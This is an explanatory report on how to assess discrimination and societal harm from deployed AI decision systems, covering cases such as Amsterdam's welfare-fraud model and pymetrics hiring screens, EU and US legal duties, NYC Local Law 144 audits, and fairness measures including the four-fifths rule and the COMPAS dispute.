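# Real-time social impact assessment of AI models: measuring discrimination and societal harm

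## What social impact assessment of a deployed AI system measures

Social impact assessment of a deployed AI system measures whether the system treats some groups worse than others while an organisation is using it, and what wider harm it causes. Some of this harm appears only in use. Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, found that it wrongly selected applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and retrained it until the gap had almost disappeared. When the city ran the retrained model on live applications from June to August 2023, new biases appeared, mostly in the opposite direction. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the retrained model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and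 the city shelved it that November.

The idea of a social impact is older than AI. *International Principles for Social Impact Assessment* (Vanclay, 2003), written for the impact assessment profession's international association, defines a social impact as any change, welcome or unwelcome, to how people live and work, or to their culture, community, political say, environment, health, rights, or fears and hopes for the future. No assessment of a hiring model will measure all of these.

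An assessor measures a stand-in for harm. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessment in several fields by the research institute Data & Society, uses "impact" for a quantity that someone has defined and can measure, and "harm" for what happens to a person. For example, a gap between men and women in a hiring algorithm's error rates is an impact, while a woman unfairly losing the job is a harm. Assessors should therefore decide which harm they are concerned with before choosing a measure, or they will drift towards whatever number is easiest to compute. *Assembling Accountability* also points out that a system can do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. Face recognition that misidentifies a suspect can lead to a wrongful arrest, but even accurate face recognition can keep people away from a protest, and no accuracy test will detect that harm.

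An impact is a change, so measuring it also requires a baseline. Amsterdam at first compared the model's mistakes with those of its own caseworkers, and found that the caseworkers were biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men. During the live pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer make this comparison. It could see that the model's mistakes fell unevenly across groups, but not whether they were more uneven than the caseworkers' mistakes would have been.

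### Allocation, representation and societal harm

Much of the literature on AI and discrimination starts from the distinction between harms of allocation and harms of representation, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach introduced to machine learning in 2017. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and kept both categories.

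An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds jobs, money, housing, care or services from some groups more than from others, or places heavier burdens on those groups. In Amsterdam, a flag let an investigator demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home, though it did not cancel anyone's benefits. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which language models recommended less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects, and other work in which automated exam scoring performed unevenly for students whose backgrounds were missing from the training data. Allocative harms are the easiest to count because each decision leaves a record, such as whether an applicant got an interview.

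Representational harm is harder to measure. It occurs when a system demeans a social group, stereotypes it, or fails to acknowledge that it exists. Shelby and colleagues cite online advertisements in which the word "arrest" appeared more often beside searches for first names associated with Black people than for names associated with white people. In another of their examples, a woman planning to marry her female partner searched for lesbian weddings and kept getting pictures of straight ones. Neither example involves a refusal that an auditor could count. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) blames loose definitions for a series of invalid measuring instruments in this area. The criticism seems fair, because if two auditors have not agreed on what makes an output demeaning, a fall in the number of demeaning outputs may reflect only a change of auditor.

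Shelby and colleagues add a category for systems that work worse for some people, such as speech recognition that makes more errors with certain speakers. In a system that makes decisions, this often leads to an allocative harm, as when a candidate doesn't get a job because the software transcribed their recorded interview incorrectly.

Societal harm is damage across a population or an institution that may not be visible in any single decision. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes it from harm to a person and from the sum of harms to a group. A biased face recognition system wrongs the people it misidentifies, but everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally, including people the system never scans. A sceptic could say this example counts the same wrong twice, but Smuha's example of public administration is harder to dismiss. When officials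 rely on a system whose reasoning they cannot assess, they become less answerable for the legality of their decisions. This weakens the rule of law, which harms even people who never apply for anything.

Such harm tends to appear late, build up through repetition, and come from many actors who each contribute only a little. It may also break no rules. Lund argues in *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's trade agency, that EU frameworks cover technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals, but not the cumulative effects of lawful systems.

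*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which screened applicants with models from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. No single employer could have found this pattern, because each had records only of its own rejections.

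### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination in allocation can lie in how a decision is made or in its results, and the two forms call for different evidence. Disparate treatment occurs when the decision depends on a person's protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law or the assessor forbids unjustified disadvantage. An example is a model that deducts points for being a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everyone alike leaves one group worse off. A model that deducts points for a gap in employment, and so marks down more women than men, has a disparate impact even if its designers didn't intend it.

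Deleting the protected attribute from the data looks like a cure, and it does stop a model from reading that attribute directly. It does not stop the model from using other features that vary with it, known as proxies. None of the 15 features in Amsterdam's model mentioned gender or racial background. The pymetrics models scored people on how they played online games, which carried no overt demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from each model before release. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact on Black applicants, a substantially lower selection rate whether or not anyone intended it, in 10.6% of the positions they could test. (The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision.)

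*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) counts reliance on a proxy as unequal treatment if the model's logic depends on group membership, even indirectly. Lawyers usually define disparate treatment more narrowly, often requiring intent. The paper's more useful point for measurement is that equal results can hide unequal treatment. A model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the totals while individual members of the group gain or lose for no good reason. Selection rates alone will not reveal this, so the assessor has to examine the model's reasoning or feed it test cases.

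Equal rates can also mislead when few members of one group apply. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) describes an employer that hires 50 of every 100 male candidates and one of every two female candidates. Both rates are 50%, but hardly any women applied, perhaps because the firm has a reputation for not hiring them. A measure based on applications cannot count the people who did not apply.

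### From environmental statements to continuous monitoring

Social impact assessment of AI systems grew out of the assessment of dams, mines and roads. In 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act introduced environmental impact statements, which described what a project would do to its surroundings and to the people living there. Social impact assessment developed alongside these statements in the 1970s and copied their form. Early practitioners often assessed social impacts as part of the environmental assessment, "usually badly", according to *Social Impact Assessment* (Vanclay, Esteves and colleagues, 2015).

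Agencies had to answer every public comment on the statements, yet according to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) the documents came to justify projects instead of holding anyone accountable for their effects, a weakness that matters for AI. Predictions made to obtain a permit encourage this because nobody has to go back and check them. The profession moved away from that model. In 2003 Vanclay insisted that assessment include monitoring and managing consequences as well as predicting them. By 2015 the guidance extended assessment from a project's conception until after its closure.

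AI impact assessment inherited both the one-off statement and the idea of following up. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from the AI Now Institute, called for public agencies to review automated decision systems before buying them, disclose them, take comments, allow challenges and renew the assessment afterwards. Many assessments in practice have been less thorough. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, a project that tries out assessments with the communities concerned, describes the conventional approach as self-reported checklists that demonstrate compliance without tracing what people experience. Even when an agency consults the people affected, it can proceed despite their objections. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that Amsterdam put its model before a council of welfare recipients, who criticised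 it sharply, and the city went on to pilot it.

Bias audits replaced some of the paperwork with numbers. The best-known example, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, bars employers from using automated hiring tools without an independent audit that compares selection rates between groups. Such an audit improves on a checklist because another auditor can repeat the calculation. But it covers only one point in time and can miss a lot, as the case of pymetrics shows. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's analysis of results, pooled across all positions, also found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact when they examined real applicants to real positions, one position at a time.

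Continuous monitoring attempts to do that kind of checking while the system runs. A program called a monitor reads decisions as the system makes them and updates an estimate of disparity. People must still make every choice that the older methods left to human judgement, beginning with which harm to measure, and monitoring adds a problem of timing.

### What "real time" can mean

Vendors and researchers use "real time" for at least three different things. The most literal is a check on every decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets out a simple version. For each application *x*, the program makes a copy *x′* with the protected features set to the privileged group's values. It scores both and records the difference, Δ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x′*), where *s* is the employer's scoring model. If one score clears the cut-off and the other does not, the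 program flags the decision. This is fast enough that the flag could reach a recruiter before a rejection goes out. But the check covers only the features on the auditor's list, so it misses any proxy left off that list.

A check on one decision also cannot reveal disparate impact, because a selection rate describes a group, not a single applicant. Measuring disparate impact requires a batch of decisions, such as a day's or a week's, sorted by group. The same tool has a batch mode that compares the groups' selection rates. It also ranks flagged decisions by the size of the score difference so that a person can review the largest differences first. "Real time" here means a figure that is a day or a week old. A shorter interval produces the figure sooner but bases it on fewer people.

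Some of the most important questions take even longer to answer. Judging whether a decision was *correct* requires an outcome label, the later fact against which the assessor checks a prediction. A lender knows at once that it has approved a loan, but may wait years to find out whether the borrower repays. In Amsterdam, the city could count flags on the day the model raised them, but it could not tell which were wrong until an investigator had looked into the cases. The 22% figure concerned wrong flags, so no dashboard could have shown it in the first hour of the pilot.

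Deployed systems often don't record all the data needed to measure harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assume that operational records typically contain the model's inputs and decisions but neither the person's protected attributes nor the true outcome. Even a complete, real-time record of decisions may therefore be insufficient to determine whom they harmed.

The model's decision is also separate from the organisation's. A recruiter may overrule the model, or may never open the applications it rejected, so testing one tool does not show what the whole process does to people. For this reason, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through successive stages of recruitment.

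### An example: one employer, five positions

For example, a hypothetical employer uses a model to screen 500 applicants a week for five positions. Each position draws 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, two groups that differ in a protected attribute. The model recommends 60% of group A applicants and 45% of group B applicants, and recruiters then decide whom to interview and hire.

By the end of the week, the employer has all 500 recommendations on file. If it also knows which group each applicant belongs to, it can compare the two rates that evening. It doesn't yet know how well the people it hires will do the job, and it may never find out how well the applicants it rejected would have done. Its records also won't show how rejection harmed those applicants, such as through months without work or a career they gave up on.

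## Deciding which harms to look for and what the law requires

The employer in the example could compute dozens of figures from its 500 weekly recommendations. To choose among them, an assessor first works out whom the screening can harm and how.

### From a decision to a list of harms

The assessor begins by describing what the system predicts, who acts on the prediction, and how the organisation made the decision before it had the system. Near the start of *AI Sustainability in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) ask whether an AI system is the right solution at all, given the existing process and the available data. They also ask whether the outcome the system optimises for is a fair and widely acceptable definition of the goal.

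If a model is designed to predict the wrong outcome, later checks may not help. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future costs. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it. The employer should likewise check whether its screening model predicts who would do the job well or just who resembles past hires.

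The next step is to list the people affected. The list includes applicants from groups A and B, as well as disabled applicants who need longer for a timed test, people who gave up halfway through the form, and recruiters who must answer for recommendations they can't explain.

The assessor then asks these people what could go wrong, partly because assessors tend to look where earlier assessors looked. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits of language models' decisions concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, that regulation also targets specified uses, and that the discovery of new harms gets too little attention. Consultation can go well beyond a survey. In one of Data & Society's pilot projects, community members try to provoke failures in a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence. In another,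 workers collect their own data on wage discrimination by algorithms. The employer could start more modestly, by interviewing a dozen rejected applicants and a local disability organisation.

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients only after it had built its model. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before deployment. At a minimum, the assessor should record each objection, the organisation's answer, and the name of the person who could have stopped the project.

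The list of harms will now be longer than anyone can monitor, so the assessor ranks them by severity, reach and reversibility. Reach is easiest to understand as a number of people. If the model recommended group B applicants at group A's rate of 60%, it would recommend 60 of them a week instead of 45, so 15 people a week miss out on a recommendation because of the gap. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) gives a similar count from Bommasani and colleagues' study of the pymetrics models. It reports that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the system had recommended all racial groups at equal rates. Reversibility often depends on how quickly someone acts. A recruiter can reinstate a wrongly rejected applicant while the job is open, but not after someone else has started work.

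It is safer to monitor every severe and irreversible harm, however few people it affects, and to rank the rest by how many people they affect, than to rank all harms by a combined score. Scoring each harm from one to five on the three scales and multiplying the scores can put a trivial harm to thousands of people above a ruinous and permanent harm to a few.

### Turning a harm into an indicator

Each harm that survives the ranking gets a row in a table. The employer's row for its most obvious harm might look like this.

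| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Group B applicants lose the chance of an interview because the model recommends them less often |
| Rank | Severe for the person; about 15 people a week; reversible only until someone fills the job |
| Indicator | Impact ratio: group B's recommendation rate divided by group A's |
| Data source | The log of recommendations, joined to a separate form on which applicants state their group |
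| Threshold | Below 0.8 over any four weeks |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, who has authority to suspend the model |
| Planned response | Within two working days, hold unsent rejections and have recruiters reread every application just below the cut-off; suspend the model if the ratio stays below 0.8 for another four weeks |

In the example week the ratio is 0.75, so three more weeks like it would require the head of recruitment to act. The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a lower ratio as a sign of adverse impact. The employer could choose a stricter threshold, but it should do so before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to set one just below the model's ratio. It should also name an owner with power over the model, because sending a weekly chart to an analyst without that power is unlikely to help the 15 applicants.

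Some harms can't be measured this way. The log of recommendations contains nothing about disabled applicants who abandoned the timed test, because the model never scored them. The employer could count unfinished tests, requests for extra time and complaints. These indicators are crude, but if the assessor deletes the row because it lacks a good number, nobody will look for the harm again.

The table also needs a date for its next revision. Leslie and colleagues ask the team to assess impacts while designing the system, after training and testing the model, and repeatedly after launch, when the team compares the impacts it predicted with what happened. Before launch, the team decides how often to reassess, in proportion to the system's potential effect on people.

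### What assessment templates require and omit

Organisations usually start from an existing template. The Turing Institute's is one of the broader ones, covering the human rights record of every supplier as well as the system itself. It is designed to supplement the data protection and equality assessments that British public bodies already carry out. But it is only guidance, and the project team both answers the questions and judges the answers.

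The European Union's AI Act contains a binding counterpart, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. It applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and not to providers, which develop it. Deployers must describe how they will use the system, identify the groups affected, assess the risks to them, and plan for oversight and complaints. As Ragnedda and Ruiu point out, the Act encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate". Article 27 also sets no numerical threshold at which a disparity becomes unacceptable. It covers a narrow set of deployers, mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. It does not cover a private employer screening applicants for its own jobs.

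The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes this assessment easier to complete. It requires the EU's AI Office to write a questionnaire for deployers and lets them reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment. However, Leslie and colleagues argue that data protection and equality assessments cover only part of what an AI system can do to people, so a deployer that copies from one may miss the harms it leaves out.

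Article 27 also takes the system's purpose as given. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, by contrast, includes the question of whether adopting AI is justified, and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST includes an explicit decision on whether to go ahead. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add four questions to any audit: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who receives the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. The question about control matters to the employer in practice, because the indicator in the table has no data source if the vendor holds the log of recommendations and the contract gives the employer no access to it.

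### Duties in the European Union

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment, credit, education and welfare. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

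When the duties begin, providers will have to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. They will also have to monitor their systems after release. The original Act required the European Commission to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but the amended version requires only guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The Act defines these to include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a finding of discrimination could be reportable. The articles on monitoring and incidents are not in the postponed chapter, but they cover high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 either.

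Many systems already in use will remain exempt for longer. A model that a provider put on the market before the deadline is subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the provider may keep selling copies of the unchanged model. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An assessor therefore needs to know when the vendor first released the model and what the vendor has changed since.

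Article 4a, which already applies, lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards where a bias check strictly requires it. It explicitly creates no obligation for deployers to carry out the check.

Ordinary discrimination law still applies. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes how the Dutch human rights institute in February 2025, and the French equalities regulator that October, found Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminatory. In France, Facebook had shown advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta rejected the French ruling and argued that its algorithm finds the people most interested. Both decisions followed an investigation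 by the campaign group Global Witness.

### Duties in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the rule that such an assessment would most often test. Applicants can still bring their own claims under the Civil Rights Act, which the order did not change, but employers now have less reason to expect a federal investigation. The administration also opposes some state AI laws. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had already repealed.

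Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have come closest to requiring the work described in this section. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems and required annual impact assessments, but it never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

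ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, obtain a human review, but they cannot sue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that it exempts many likely users of such tools. In October the attorney general's office said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

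*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy law take effect on the same day, though they apply only to businesses that the privacy law covers. For employers, the state's employment discrimination law probably matters more. PYMNTS reports that regulators say this law applies fully to automated systems, so an employer cannot blame the software. Regulations in force since October 2025 also make an employer's testing for bias, including how recent and thorough it was, relevant evidence in a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to measure bias even though no rule prescribes the measurement.

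New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the audit must report selection rates, or the share of each group scoring above the median, along with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability, and it lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it fully. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

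### What happened under Local Law 144

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates, including 11 that had posted both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The duty applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, weighs it more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these. The employer in the example, whose recruiters make the final choice, could plausibly decide that it is exempt. Of 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot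 tell whether an employer is exempt or disobeying the law, which is the situation the study's title refers to.

Some employers may have withheld their audits. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial incentive to do this, because fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could serve as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

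The published results need the same caution. *Null Compliance* found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one such ratio in 53% of them. The results differ partly because the samples differ and partly because a single audit reports many ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across a large share of audits. Employers can therefore look better by quoting the share of ratios rather than the share of audits, which critics can quote instead.

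Missing data make both figures less certain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, and the tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Suppose 50 more applicants, in addition to the example's 500, had left the question blank. Group B's rate could then be between 45/150 and 95/150, or 30% to 63%. The impact ratio, using group A's rate of 60%, could be between 0.50 and 1.06, though the audit would report 0.75.

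Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the deliberately extreme assumption that every missing applicant belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

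Some audits contained little evidence about the tool. The law allows "test data" where an employer has too few real records, and about one in six audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions.

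Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

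The gap between one problem and 17 is also relevant to whether templates change what assessors find, because the department had a workbook for these reviews and did not use it. It also did not consult the city's technology office. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the Comptroller's staff differed in more than their procedure and had set out to find failures. The department has since accepted most of the recommendations and promised written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

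### Who decides what is fair

The EU is leaving much more to companies than New York did. The details of its bias tests will come from a technical standard, prEN 18283, which was still a draft open for comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, the draft has providers identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a fairness measure for each risk, and set their tolerance for error before testing. They record this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation.

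Napolitano objects that the people affected never see these choices. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and nobody has a right to know in advance which definition of fairness a provider chose or how much disparity it was willing to accept. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own systems, and a provider can declare that its system isn't high-risk. A provider that does so must document that judgement and register the system. The authorities can ask to see the document, but a rejected applicant cannot.

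There is still a good case for flexibility. The common measures of fairness conflict when groups differ in their underlying rates, and Napolitano accepts that no single choice is right. A tolerance suitable for job advertisements may be reckless in welfare investigations. The EU's stated reason for dropping the compulsory monitoring template is that providers can then fit monitoring to their own organisation. Businesses do not want flexibility in everything, however. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado's promise of lenient enforcement is not binding and gives companies no basis for planning. The Chamber would prefer a written grace period of at least twelve months.

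New York's experience suggests that rules on coverage, data and publication matter more than the choice of measure. The city fixed the formula, but employers still decided whether the law covered them and, in many cases, which data to use and whether anyone saw the result. *Null Compliance* recommends defining the law's scope by what a tool does, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it, and both studies of the law call for a public repository of audits in a standard format. Under such rules, a provider could still choose its own measure, as long as it published the choice, the reason and the tolerance before the test.

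The draft standard has another gap, which publication would not fill. It requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends testing the system's real-world outcomes. The vendor of a hiring model could therefore meet the standard without learning whom its customers hired.

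## Choosing a measure of discrimination and the unit to compare

The employer in the example uses the impact ratio as its indicator, with a threshold of 0.8. A different measure could have led to a different conclusion about the same 500 recommendations. Most assessments use one or more of four measures. In this table, A is the group with the highest selection rate and B is the group that the assessor compares with it.

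| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | selection rate of B ÷ selection rate of A | How do B's chances compare with those of the most-selected group? | Decisions and group membership |
| Demographic parity difference | selection rate of A − selection rate of B | How many more people per 100 does the model select from A? | Decisions and group membership |
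| Equalized odds difference | the larger of the two gaps between A and B, in true positive rate and in false positive rate | Does the model make more mistakes about one group? | Decisions, group membership and outcome labels |
| Calibration within groups | for every score *r*, the outcome occurs in a share *r* of the people with that score, in A and in B | Does a score mean the same thing for both groups? | Scores, group membership and outcome labels |

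In hiring, the true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants the model recommends, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it recommends.

In the example week, the impact ratio is 0.75 and the demographic parity difference is 15 percentage points. The other two measures can't be calculated until outcome labels are available.

The ratio and the difference can lead to different conclusions. Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025), in *Demographic Benchmarking*, count a difference of up to 10 percentage points as fair, and a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If a model recommends 90% of group A and 75% of group B, the difference fails and the ratio, at 0.83, passes. If it recommends 10% and 6%, the difference passes and the ratio, at 0.6, fails. The ratio is usually the better choice for a competitive job, where a gap of a few points can be most of a group's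 chance of being selected. It works badly when nearly everyone succeeds. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 95% of the other has a ratio of 0.97, but refuses the second group 2.5 times as often.

Measures with similar names can also differ. *Demographic Benchmarking* defines an "odds difference" that adds the gap in false positive rates to the gap in true positive rates. Suppose a model recommends 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in group A, but 60% and 40% in group B. The true positive gap is −20 points and the false positive gap is +20, so the odds difference is zero, a perfect score, even though the model is much worse at judging group B. The measure in the table takes the larger gap, ignoring its sign, and gives 20 points.

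### COMPAS and why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a score that some US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

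Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk label meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants given that label, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white reoffended. Both sides had calculated correctly, but ProPublica was comparing error rates, while Northpointe was defending something close to calibration.

A score can pass one test and fail the other. For example, suppose a court rates 100 people from each of two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk reoffend, so the score is perfectly calibrated.

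| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Low scorers | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Base rate (everyone who reoffends) | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| False positive rate (high scorers among those who don't reoffend) | 20 of 60, or 33% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| Miss rate (low scorers among those who reoffend) | 10 of 40, or 25% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

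The pattern resembles the one in Broward County, although people with the same risk get the same score in both groups. Group 1 has more high scorers, so it also has more high scorers who don't reoffend. It has fewer people who don't reoffend overall, so these high scorers make up a larger share of them.

The conflict follows from the definitions. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* its true positive rate and *v* the share of its high scorers who reoffend. For each person whom the court correctly labels high risk, it wrongly labels (1 − *v*)/*v* others. Dividing the wrong labels by the number of people who don't reoffend gives

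false positive rate = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If two groups have the same *t* and *v* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives or no true positives. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores with many levels.

The court could equalise the false positive rates by treating only about 21 of group 1's 50 high scorers as high risk. But it would then treat people with the same 60% risk differently because of their group. It would also miss more than two-thirds of the people in group 1 who reoffend, up from a quarter.

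An assessor therefore has to decide which failure matters most in the particular use. If a high score can keep someone in jail, a gap in false positive rates means that innocent people in one group are kept in jail more often, which would be hard to justify ignoring. Calibration matters to a judge who has to interpret the score, but it is a weak guarantee on its own. A court could give everyone in group 2 a score of 30%, which would be perfectly calibrated but would ignore everything the court knew about them as individuals.

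The employer has to start with selection rates because they are the only measures it can calculate now. Equal selection rates can also conflict with accuracy. If a larger share of group A's applicants were suitable, even a model that made no mistakes would recommend the groups at different rates.

### The four-fifths rule and the test for chance

The 0.8 threshold dates from 1978, when the main US agencies that enforced employment discrimination law adopted common guidelines. The current text from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) allows exceptions to the four-fifths rule. A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A smaller disparity can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying.

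Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the rule is also not a legal test of discrimination. Courts have treated it as a rule of thumb and usually ask whether chance could explain the disparity. Raghavan and Kim illustrate the difference with two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the other hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have found adverse impact against men.

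An exact calculation strengthens the point. If both firms chose their hires at random, the smaller firm would get two or fewer women among its five hires half the time, and the larger firm would get 20 or fewer women about 7% of the time. The larger firm's result is suggestive, but it would not meet the usual standard of proof either.

For larger samples, the usual test is the two-proportion *z*-test. It divides the gap in selection rates by the amount that such a gap would typically vary by chance:

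*z* = (*s*A − *s*B) / √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

*s*A and *s*B are the selection rates, *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the groups' true rates are equal, *z* falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

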